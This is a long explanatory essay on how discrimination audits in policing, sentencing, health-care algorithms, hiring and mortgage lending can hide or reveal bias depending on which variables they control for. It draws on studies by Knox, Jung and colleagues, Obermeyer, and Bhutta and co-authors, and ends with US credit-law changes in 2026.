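The smallest positive number covers the most discrimination, because it averages over 1,600 encounters in which nobody would have made a stop.

In the New York data, the figure rises from 10% to 39% because the two percentages measure different things. The 10% is an estimate of the share of force that came from unequal treatment after the stop, and the 39% also includes discrimination in the stops themselves. The extra 232,000 cases are uses of force that white civilians would not have experienced because officers would not have stopped them. Someone could therefore accept both figures. The parties disagree about whether 10% is a fair estimate even of the treatment after the stop. That depends on the assumptions, and for officers' use of force Knox and colleagues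 have the better argument.

A city deciding whether to restrict stops needs an estimate of the effect that includes the stops, while a prosecutor's office checking its own lawyers needs the second-stage effect. The office can estimate that effect if it keeps good files.

### Estimating who is missing

An auditor who knows how many people of each group the officers encountered can easily calculate the effect over all encounters. In the example, it is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.02. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues suggest counting passing cars with highway cameras and matching licence plates to police records. Few pedestrian datasets include comparable counts.

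Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, reduce what the auditor has to know. They estimate a causal risk ratio, the risk of force per encounter for minority civilians divided by the risk for white civilians:

risk ratio = (minority force rate / white force rate) × (odds that a stop involves a minority civilian / odds that an encounter does)

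Both force rates are per stop. In the example, the ratio is (0.25/0.30) × (2/1) = 1.67, which matches the ratio of 50 uses of force to 30. The auditor needs to know the racial mix of encounters but not their number, and can drop the assumptions about white-only stops and the severity of discriminatory stops. The auditor must still assume that race is as good as random across encounters.

For New York, comparing only recorded stops gives a ratio of 1.29 between Black and white civilians. Estimating the racial mix of encounters from a survey of the metropolitan area's residents gives a corrected ratio of 13.6, and using a national survey of people's contacts with the police gives 32.3. Zhao and colleagues call these data crude approximations.

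The results are hard to reconcile with the earlier correction. If officers make no white-only stops and race is random across encounters, the second factor in the formula equals 1/(1 − ρ), which is about 1.5 when ρ is 0.32. Getting from 1.29 to 13.6 takes a factor of 10.5, which implies that officers would not have made about 90% of their stops of Black civilians if those civilians had been white. More likely, residents are a poor stand-in for the people officers encounter, especially if the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. The ratio then includes the effect of deployment, which may be unjust but is not a difference in how officers treat the people they meet.

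In 2025, the economists Felipe Goncalves, Steven Mello and Emily Weisburst used differences between officers to estimate the unrecorded population. Suppose two officers work alternate shifts on the same beat and encounter similar people, but one stops 10 white civilians a month and the other stops 22. The first officer must be letting at least 12 white civilians a month pass whom the other would have stopped. Estimating the full number means extrapolating to an imaginary officer who stops everyone eligible, much as the Michigan researchers extrapolated to a screener whose calls never lead to foster care.

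### Do officers encounter the same people?

Two officers on the same beat may encounter different people because they choose which blocks to walk. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) examines what happens if those choices are related to how readily an officer uses force.

Suppose two officers make equal numbers of stops, and each uses force at the same rate on minority and white civilians. The first officer uses force in 30% of stops, and 60% of the people stopped are minority civilians. For the second officer, the figures are 10% and 40%. Together they use force on 22% of the minority civilians they stop and 18% of the white civilians. This 4-point gap arises even though neither officer discriminates in using force. The first officer may, however, have chosen where to make stops for racial reasons.

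Leavitt and colleagues test how much of this it would take to undermine the New York finding. They limit the data to stops of men aged 17 to 26, leave out cases where a dispatcher sent the officer after a particular suspect, and compare encounters with the same recorded place, time and patrol conditions. Then they proceed in two steps:

1. They choose a level of discrimination in stops and add the missing white encounters to the data as cases without force. In the assault and jaywalking example, adding 100 white jaywalkers lowers the white force rate from 30% to 15%, and the gap goes from −5 to +10 points.
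2. They let the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian differ between otherwise similar encounters by up to a factor Γ, and calculate the least favourable result for a finding of discrimination.

With discrimination in stops set at 0.34, the finding loses statistical significance once Γ reaches 1.33. Above that value, no assumed level of discrimination in stops restores significance in the main analysis. Census data limit how much the racial mix can vary within a patrol area, but using those limits raises the threshold only to 1.36 or 1.37. A Γ of that size is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 58% chance that an encounter involves a minority civilian. About 77% of the encounters took place in areas where the racial mix varied enough to allow a difference that large.

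This makes the New York finding fragile, but it doesn't make the opposite conclusion likely. The calculation assumes the worst possible pattern of encounters, and nobody has shown that officers' movements follow it. Even past the threshold, most of the effects consistent with the data are positive. Better records of where officers walked would do more to resolve the question, since beat information is missing for about 80% of the stops.

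### The charge as a control

Sentencing studies have more complete records, but many control for the recommended sentence, which depends on the charges prosecutors chose. Suppose federal agents arrest two men for equally serious armed robberies. The prosecutor charges one with robbery alone and adds a gun charge for the other, which carries a mandatory five extra years. The judge gives each man the lowest sentence recommended for his charges, four years for the first and nine for the second. An audit that controls for the recommended sentence finds no disparity, although the second man will spend five more years in prison for equally serious conduct.

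The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, uses such a control in its models: the presumptive sentence, which is the bottom of the guideline range after allowing for any mandatory minimum. This suits an audit of judges because they receive cases after prosecutors have shaped them. The Commission reported in 2012 that Black men received sentences 19.5% longer than those of similar white men between December 2007 and September 2011. In 2023, it reported a difference of 13.4% for fiscal years 2017 to 2021.

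For a 2014 article, the economist Marit Rehavi and the legal scholar Sonja Starr linked federal records from arrest through sentencing and compared people by arrest offence and criminal history instead of by the charge that prosecutors chose. These initial characteristics explained most of the large raw racial gap in sentences, but Black defendants still received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants. Prosecutors' initial charging decisions, especially decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences, accounted for most of the remaining difference. The odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times as high for Black arrestees as for comparable white arrestees. If 20% of the white arrestees faced one, about 30% of the Black arrestees would.

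The Commission's estimates are larger even though its models remove the disparity that comes from charging. But the studies cover different years and cases and use different controls, so subtracting one estimate from the other would not isolate the prosecutors' share. The Commission's figures could also understate unequal treatment by judges, as controlling for a biased grade can. If prosecutors charge Black defendants more harshly, their conduct will on average have been less serious than that of white defendants with the same presumptive sentence.

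Rehavi and Starr compare people with the same arrest offence, which moves the starting point back only as far as the arrest. If agents pursue Black suspects more readily, or record a more serious offence for the same conduct, the comparison will miss that too.

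## Can an auditor condition on something better than the system's own score?

An auditor could hold constant whatever the system's score or label is supposed to measure, such as a patient's need for care or the chance that a pedestrian is carrying a weapon, instead of moving the comparison back to an earlier stage. This means choosing a reference qualification, and a good one lets the auditor compare equally sick or equally risky people without relying on the organisation's opinion of them.

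### Included-variable bias

The legal scholar Ian Ayres uses the term included-variable bias for the distortion caused by controlling for something that should not excuse a disparity. His example is the diploma rule in *Griggs*. *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, turns that example into a small model. A company promotes only employees with diplomas. An employee with a diploma has a chance of promotion equal to the share of colleagues with less experience, which averages 50%. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and both groups are equally experienced.

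The racial gap averages 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 20 percentage points among employees with the same experience, but it is zero among those who also have the same diploma status.

In the model, experience is fully relevant to the job and the diploma is irrelevant, but most real variables are somewhere in between. A postcode can be a proxy for race and also carry some legitimate information. An auditor risks omitted-variable bias by leaving it out and included-variable bias by conditioning on it.

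Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose letting each variable count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision is meant to target. They call the method risk-adjusted regression. For police frisks, where the aim is to find weapons, it works like this:

1. Estimate each person's risk from everything recorded before the decision, including race and possible proxies for it. The auditor fits a model to the people whom officers frisked, then applies it to everyone they stopped.
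2. Regress the decision on group and estimated risk, and nothing else. The coefficient on group gives the difference in the odds of a frisk between people who were equally likely to have a weapon.
3. Work out how much the answer could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

Jung and colleagues use the example of sex and reoffending to explain why the first step includes race, which may look odd in a test for discrimination. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that ignored sex would overstate women's risk. Judges who treated women according to their true risk would then look lenient.

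### Frisks in New York

The method's main test used 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. Jung and colleagues estimated risk from the frisks in the first two years and compared decisions in the last two.

| What the comparison holds constant | Odds of a frisk, Black relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
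| All recorded variables | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk, precinct and type of location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The standard regression made the disparity look small because it controlled for variables that were related to race but predicted weapons poorly, such as "furtive movements", a reason officers could tick on the stop form. The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than even the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people, yet officers frisked 44% of the white people and 57% to 58% of the others.

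None of this shows that officers meant to discriminate. Jung and colleagues also simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race, given the other recorded variables. The standard regression correctly found almost no difference in treatment. At equal risk, though, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers acted on cues that had little to do with weapons.

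A single ratio can also hide a reversal. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. Which of these two groups fared worse overall therefore depends on how the auditor averages over risk levels. Both groups fared worse than white people at every risk level.

For the third step, Jung and colleagues assumed there was a factor that officers saw but did not record, and that it tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon. The disparities remained no matter how common the factor was in each group. To check that tripling the odds was a demanding test, they deleted from their simulated data 20 variables describing the circumstances of the stop. The resulting range still included the true disparity.

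The newer version of the method makes fewer assumptions about the form of the error. The auditor limits the average distance between true risk R and estimated risk R̂:

(1/n) Σᵢ |Rᵢ − R̂ᵢ| ≤ ε

A computer then searches for the true risks that would make the disparity as small or as large as possible while matching the share of frisked people who had weapons. Jung and colleagues use an ε of 0.7 percentage points to represent severe confounding, a large error when only 1.7% of people carry a weapon. An error of that size could reverse the sign of the disparity in precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped were not white, but the citywide result is more robust.

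Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, found a similar pattern in about 1.5 million stops recorded across California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk. The researchers also evaluated policies of searching everyone above a chosen level of estimated risk. Some would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. This matters because a plaintiff can win a disparate impact case by showing that a workable, less discriminatory alternative exists.

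### The health-cost algorithm

Finding a weapon is close to the purpose of a frisk. Many scores predict something further from their purpose, and the best-known example comes from US health care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors published a study in *Science* on commercial software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The case is now historical, with data from 2013 to 2015 at one large academic hospital.

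The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically flagged anyone above the 97th percentile for a programme that helps people with complex needs. Doctors had some discretion over patients who scored lower.

An audit that compared automatic flagging rates for Black and white patients with equal scores would have passed the programme, because the same cutoff applied to everyone. Obermeyer and his co-authors instead compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients were sicker.

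The software predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

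The illness count is also imperfect, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was larger than the count shows.

The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than they would have had if they were as healthy as white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In October 2019, New York State regulators asked Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate.

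Risk-adjusted regression might not have revealed this. An auditor who used future cost as the outcome would have estimated much the same risks as the software did and passed the programme too.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even an auditor who chooses the right outcome can often observe it only for people whom the system treated in a particular way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts can observe whether defendants return for trial only among those a judge released, and police learn who has a weapon mainly by searching people.

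Suppose officers stop 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people whose forms are identical. In each group, 40% give a nervous answer that the form does not record. Of the nervous people, 4% have a weapon, compared with 1% of the others, so 2.2% of each group has a weapon. Officers frisk only the nervous white people, but they frisk every Black person. They find weapons on 4% of the white people they frisk and 2.2% of the Black people, and the auditor wrongly concludes from these rates that the white group was riskier.

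The true disparity is already 60 percentage points, and the error makes it look even less justified. Something similar could have happened in the New York data. Officers frisked a smaller share of the white people they stopped, so those frisks may have been more selective in ways the forms did not record. Sensitivity analysis shows how much this could affect the results, but it can't remove the problem.

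**Near-random assignment.** In a 2022 article, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated the share of defendants in each racial group who would commit misconduct if released, which they could not observe directly. They defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested again before trial. They used the quasi-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The Michigan child-protection study borrowed this method.

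About two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other third came from differences in that potential.

This works only if assignment to judges is as good as random, judges affect misconduct only through the release decision, and the pattern among real judges continues up to the imaginary one. A company whose managers choose whom to interview usually can't meet the first condition.

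*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses records from before anyone could receive the treatment. It examines what share of the patients who would die without Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, received it. Deaths from before the drug became available show how likely each kind of patient was to die without it.

From these records, the auditor can learn how many patients needed the drug, but not which of them got it. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without the drug and doctors give it to 50. Then between 40 and 50 of the treated patients needed it, so between 44% and 56% of those who needed it got it. But if only one patient would die without the drug and doctors treat 20, that rate could be either 0% or 100%. Death was similarly rare among the real Covid patients, so the data alone set no useful bounds on the rate.

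Byun and colleagues narrowed the bounds by assuming a limit on how well doctors could tell which patients would die. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, they let the chance of treatment differ by at most a factor γ between those who would die and those who would survive anyway. Up to a γ of 1.11, the treatment rate was definitely lower among needy Black patients than among needy white patients. At that value, if doctors treat 20% of the patients who would survive anyway, they treat between 18% and 22% of similar patients who would die.

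To judge whether 1.11 is high, they measured how much diabetes, a well-known risk factor, changed the chance of treatment, and got a factor of 1.09. The margin is thin. One unrecorded factor as influential as diabetes would not overturn the finding, but two together might. (The comparison between Black and Asian patients holds up to 1.21.)

The method also assumes that patients with the same characteristics faced the same untreated risk before and after the drug became available, and that the mix of needy patients within each racial group did not change. Both assumptions are doubtful here because US regulators authorised Paxlovid in December 2021, just as the Omicron variant was becoming dominant.

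### Outcomes that are biased themselves

Label bias is a different problem, in which the recorded outcome is a distorted measure of what the auditor wants to know. Random assignment of judges doesn't fix it. Arnold and his co-authors can estimate how many released defendants the police would arrest again, but if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the estimate will include that difference.

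In hiring, an experiment can measure some of the bias in the labels. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier study in which researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable apart from age. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older applicants, two groups which the paper combined.

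The researchers had designed the résumés to be equally good, so the callback rates should have been equal. Sariola and colleagues used a machine-learning model to estimate how much age had affected each applicant's chances. They then took callbacks from the younger applicants whom age seemed to have helped most and gave them to the older applicants it seemed to have hurt most, until the rates matched. On the full data, this takes about 400 changes in each direction, or 2% of all labels.

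That was enough to reverse an audit. Sariola and colleagues trained a hiring classifier on data from which they had deleted some rejected older applicants to equalise the callback rates, a common way to reduce bias. They then measured its false positive rate, the share of applicants without a callback whom it wrongly recommended:

| Labels used for the audit | False positive rate, younger minus older applicants |
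|---|---|
| Employers' original decisions | −3.1 points |
| Repaired decisions | +4.2 points |

The classifier seemed to favour older applicants when judged by the employers' own decisions, but it favoured younger ones when judged by the repaired labels. A neural network trained in the same way had a gap of 9.5 points when measured against the repaired labels. The first classifier's gap fell to 1.7 points when Sariola and colleagues repaired the training data as well.

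The experiment is good evidence about the net number of biased decisions, but it doesn't reveal which individual decisions were biased. The model can only estimate which ones were, and the audit results depend on those estimates. The evidence that repairing the training data helps is also somewhat circular, because the same procedure produced the test labels. And because the applicants are fictitious, nobody knows which of them would have done the job well.

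### Does "equal risk" solve the problem?

Arnold and his co-authors compare defendants who would behave the same way if released, while Jung and colleagues compare people with the same estimated risk. These similar-sounding comparisons can give very different answers.

Suppose a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants. Some have a 10% risk of misconduct and the others 50%, and nobody can predict more precisely than that. The judge releases everyone with a 10% risk and detains everyone with a 50% risk.

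| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, all released | 80 | 60 |
| High risk, all detained | 20 | 40 |
| Released, among those who would commit misconduct | 8 of 18 (44%) | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| Released, among those who would not | 72 of 82 (88%) | 54 of 74 (73%) |

There is no gap between defendants of equal risk. Arnold and his co-authors' measure still gives a disparity of 16 points, because it weights the gaps in the last two rows by the overall share of people in each category. Grossman and colleagues argue that this makes such measures unsuitable for disparate impact cases. To eliminate the disparity, the judge would have to detain some low-risk white defendants or release some high-risk Black defendants.

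The objection is persuasive when the risk estimates are as good as anyone could make them, but much weaker when the audited organisation produced the information behind them. In the earlier promotion example, managers marked group B down, yet the rating predicted skill about equally well in both groups. An auditor who had only the ratings and group membership would therefore find almost no gap in promotions at equal risk, despite the 6-point gap among people who had the skill.

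This can happen even when managers aren't hostile. If they can't observe skill well and rely on group averages instead, their ratings can be accurate on average for each group but too low for skilled members of the lower-scoring group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Risk-adjusted regression can't detect it from the ratings alone, because the auditor's risk estimates contain the same group averages.

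With better information, the two measures would give closer results. If the auditor gave everyone an accurate skill test and added the results to the risk model, each person's estimated chance of success would be close to 0 or 1, and the comparison at equal risk would also find 6 points. So the auditor has to decide whether to judge the organisation by the information it used or by the information it could reasonably have collected. The comparison at equal risk seems fairer for the judge in the table, who had the best information available, but using it for the employer would excuse the disputed ratings.

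Better information about the wrong outcome doesn't help, though. Obermeyer and his co-authors also trained their own models on the hospital's data, using the same inputs to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, although an auditor could have called either outcome "risk".

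## How do lending and insurance audits treat credit scores and risk tiers?

Many audits of US mortgage lenders hold the applicant's credit score constant. Lenders rarely calculate this score, so it looks like a safer control than a grade or rating that the audited organisation assigned. But it is only the first of several variables that other parts of the mortgage system produce before the lender decides.

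### From credit score to interest rate

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the usual steps in a mortgage application. A loan officer or website first checks the applicant's credit score and stated income and recommends a type of loan. Some people with low scores then give up. The others submit documents, and the lender enters their details into automated underwriting software, most often Desktop Underwriter, which is run by Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys and guarantees mortgages. The software either recommends approval or does not, and an underwriter at the lender makes the final decision.

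| Variable | Who produces it |
|---|---|
| Credit score | A scoring company, using records from earlier lenders |
| Debt relative to income | The lender, from the applicant's documents and credit report |
| Loan relative to property value | The applicant's down payment and an appraiser's valuation |
| Software recommendation | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to riskier borrowers |
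| Approval or denial | The lender's underwriter |
| Interest rate and fees | The guarantor's charges, the lender's markup and the borrower's choice of upfront payments |

Lenders can depart from the recommendation in either direction. Many apply stricter requirements of their own, called "overlays". The software may not use race or neighbourhood.

### How the denial gap shrinks

Bhutta and his co-authors, economists in the Federal Reserve System, used the confidential version of the data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Unlike the public version, it includes credit scores and software recommendations. Their main sample has almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate loans. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants.

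| Held constant | Black minus white denials, points | Hispanic minus white | Asian minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt, loan-to-value, income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month, lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The last two rows also control for loan type and purpose. The Asian-white gap grows in the second row because the software, unlike the lenders, treated Asian applicants slightly more favourably than white ones.

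In a larger sample of about 9.5 million applications, which includes those without a recommendation, the raw Black-white gap is 11.6 points. It falls to 8.4 with controls for income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month, then to 5.0 when the credit score is added, 3.2 with debt and loan-to-value, and 2.7 with the identity of the lender. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the controls are added, so the 3.4-point drop from adding the credit score can't be read as the score's share of the gap.

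The software withheld its recommendation from Black applicants 8.5 percentage points more often than from white applicants. Lenders denied about 60% of the applications it did not recommend and 7% of those it did. Multiplying the 8.5-point gap by this difference of about 53 points, as for the two-tier lender, gives about 4.5 points, close to the 4.8-point fall in the first table. If every lender had followed the software, the gap in denial rates would still have been 8.5 points.

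### What the remaining two points measure

The remaining gap concerns whether lenders use their discretion to treat Black applicants worse than white applicants with the same score, debts and recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues say they are testing for disparate treatment by lenders. They leave aside errors in credit reports, disparate impact and discrimination earlier in an applicant's life.

A small remaining gap is therefore not evidence that the score or the software ranks people fairly. During the study period, for example, Desktop Underwriter did not count on-time rent payments in applicants' favor, which may have made reliable tenants look riskier than they were.

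Two points may also be too high as an estimate of disparate treatment. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the software recommended Black applicants 1.5 points less often than white ones. It does not use race, so the difference must come from something missing from the data, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues also grouped the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied similar white applicants. The Black-white gap in denials was 0.7 points among the most lenient third and 3.8 points among the strictest third. They infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards to characteristics the data don't show.

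The first piece of evidence seems stronger than the second. Adding each third's deviation to the average white denial rate of 8% gives white denial rates of about 4.5% for the lenient lenders and 17.6% for the strict ones. The gaps between Black and similar white applicants are about 16% and 22% of those rates. We would see much the same pattern if all lenders denied Black applicants about a fifth more often than similar white applicants.

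The software's results also showed almost no unexplained difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so unrecorded risks of the kind it measures can't explain much of their gaps. Lenders often attributed these denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. But a lender can influence whether an application is complete. In a separate survey of people who obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays.

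Even so, a 2-point gap is much smaller than the roughly 8 points that Alicia Munnell and her co-authors found for Black and Hispanic applicants in a 1996 study of Boston, which also had detailed financial controls. The *Journal of Finance* version of the newer study, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), also reports remaining gaps of 1 to 2 points.

### The dispute over The Markup's analysis

Journalists can't use the confidential data. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how the news site The Markup analyzed 2.4 million applications in 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government insurance. Lenders had dismissed earlier reporting because it lacked debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and credit scores. The government had since released both ratios, and The Markup included them in a logistic regression with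 17 variables.

Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely as similar white applicants to be refused. The figure was 1.7 for Native American, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander, and 1.4 for Latino applicants. These appear to be ratios of odds, not probabilities. The distinction matters little for the racial comparisons, but a lot for the finding that people with the heaviest debts were "nearly 46 times as likely" to be denied. If lenders refused 5% of applicants with light debts, 46 times the odds would mean refusing about 71% of those with the heaviest debts, or 14 times the rate.

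The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis still had no credit scores or histories. Martinez acknowledges the omission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which publishes the data, withholds scores to protect applicants' privacy. Fairway, one of the lenders named in the investigation, said its own analysis controlled for credit characteristics and found no significant disparities. Outsiders could not check this with the public data.

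The industry was right that including the credit score changes the estimate a lot. The closest comparison in the Federal Reserve study is home-purchase loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy. With the full controls, lenders denied Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than white applicants, and the average denial rate was 5.1%. Black applicants' odds of denial were therefore very roughly 1.3 times those of white applicants, rather than 1.8 times. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* describes an FDIC study of 2020 data in which controls explained about 70% of the difference in denial rates for conventional loans. Denial rates for Black and Hispanic applicants remained 2 to 3 percentage points higher.

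Controlling for the credit score settles less than the industry suggested. It is appropriate for auditing underwriters, who see the score, but not for auditing whether equally reliable borrowers have equal access to mortgages.

The Markup also controlled for the white share of the population where the property is located. This control could hide discrimination, because it removes part of the effect if lenders are stricter in Black neighbourhoods.

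Both studies also hold the type of loan constant. The Markup studied only conventional loans, while Bhutta and colleagues controlled for loan type. The mortgage bankers complained that leaving out FHA loans gave an incomplete picture of access to credit. But loan officers recommend the type of loan, so an auditor who added FHA loans and controlled for type would miss any steering of Black applicants towards FHA loans.

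### The guarantors' pricing grid

Audits can examine interest rates as well as denials. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) uses the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge for their guarantees as a benchmark for rates. A grid sets part of the charge based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Because the guarantor bears the loss if the borrower defaults, a lender has little credit-risk reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same cell of the grid.

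Suppose the grid adds 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate in a good cell and 0.5 in a bad one. The good cell contains 70% of white borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers, and the lender adds another 0.05 points for every Black borrower:

raw gap = (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.5 − 0.1) + 0.05 = 0.17

gap within cells = 0.05

Bartlett and colleagues estimated the second kind of gap and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than white borrowers with equivalent risk. They estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year, down from $765 million in an earlier working paper. Online fintech lenders had disparities similar to those of other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitised.

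The grid is a good benchmark for judging the lender because the lender didn't design it and doesn't carry most of the risk, though a guarantor can make a lender take back a faulty loan. But an audit of the mortgage system needs to cover the grid too, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac chose its boundaries and charges, and the credit score determines which row a borrower falls in. The 0.12 points that come from the grid in the example might reflect real differences in risk or an inaccurate score.

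Researchers also disagree about what counts as the price of a mortgage. Borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront in return for a lower interest rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that differences in discount points offset racial gaps in interest rates. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same schedule of rates and points, but the two groups ended up with different combinations. Bhutta and Hizmo suggest that differences in available cash or preferences may explain this. Different advice from loan officers could also explain it, in which case holding points constant would remove part of the lender's own influence from the measured gap.

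In the 2018–2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers' interest rates were 0.10 percentage points higher without financial controls and 0.01 points higher with them. The gap in upfront fees fell from 0.11% of the loan to 0.02%. These figures cover only people who got a mortgage.

### How earlier credit decisions enter the score

A credit score bought from an outside company can still reflect earlier lending decisions. Desktop Underwriter considers the length of a person's credit history, late payments, recent credit inquiries and the share of available credit they use, all of which lenders influence. Credit scores draw on similar records.

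Suppose two people each owe $600 on a credit card, but one bank gave the first a limit of $3,000 and another gave the second a limit of $1,000. The first is using 20% of the available credit and the second 60%, so the second will look riskier to the next lender, who may then set another low limit. Someone whom every bank refuses has no card with which to build a credit history, and each new application can add another inquiry to their credit report.

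This mechanism follows from what the scores measure, but we can't infer from it how much of the racial gap in scores comes from past credit decisions. Black mortgage applicants in the Federal Reserve study had an average score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants. Differences in income, wealth and employment could produce much of that gap even if past credit decisions had no effect.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) find that credit scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contain less information. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut disparities in mortgage approval by about half. Past refusals can leave a file thin, but so can youth, recent immigration or a preference for paying cash. The study supports checking the score's accuracy separately for each group, but it doesn't measure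 how past refusals affect scores.

### US credit law in late 2026

The CFPB implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of lending, through Regulation B. For decades, the regulation recognised disparate-impact claims under the "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule of April 22, reversed that position. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

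The change took effect on July 21, 2026, but the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency told Congress in the spring that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues, and the parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor thinks the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29. Rouzer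 (2026) announced that suit for the National Consumer Law Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages but not, for example, ordinary car loans or credit cards.

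The new rule makes the choice of controls more important. Bhutta and colleagues argue that stronger fair-lending enforcement could do little to narrow the denial gap, because measures of credit risk account for most of it. That follows if enforcement means looking for disparate treatment by lenders. In a disparate-impact case, a regulator can also examine whether a scoring model or an overlay is justified and whether a less harmful alternative exists, but federal credit regulators have now largely stopped doing so.

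### Colorado's unfinished insurance tests

Insurers also sort people into risk tiers, and Colorado has tried to regulate how they test the results. A 2021 state law covers their use of external consumer data, which can include credit scores, and of models built on that data. The law treats a disproportionately bad outcome for a racial group as unfair only if it exceeds what a reasonable connection to insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs, can explain.

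Suppose a car insurer charges $900 in its better tier and $1,300 in its worse tier. Among drivers with the same cars and driving records, 60% of white customers and 40% of Black customers get the better tier, so white customers pay $1,060 on average and Black customers pay $1,140. An audit that controls only for car and driving record would show this $80 gap, but one that also controls for tier would show no gap.

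The auditor then needs to compare the two groups' claims. If both groups cost the insurer $800 a year on average, losses don't explain the $80 difference in premiums. If they cost $800 and $860, premiums are in almost the same proportion to losses in both groups. But the insurer decides which claims to pay, so its recorded losses are also partly a product of the system being audited.

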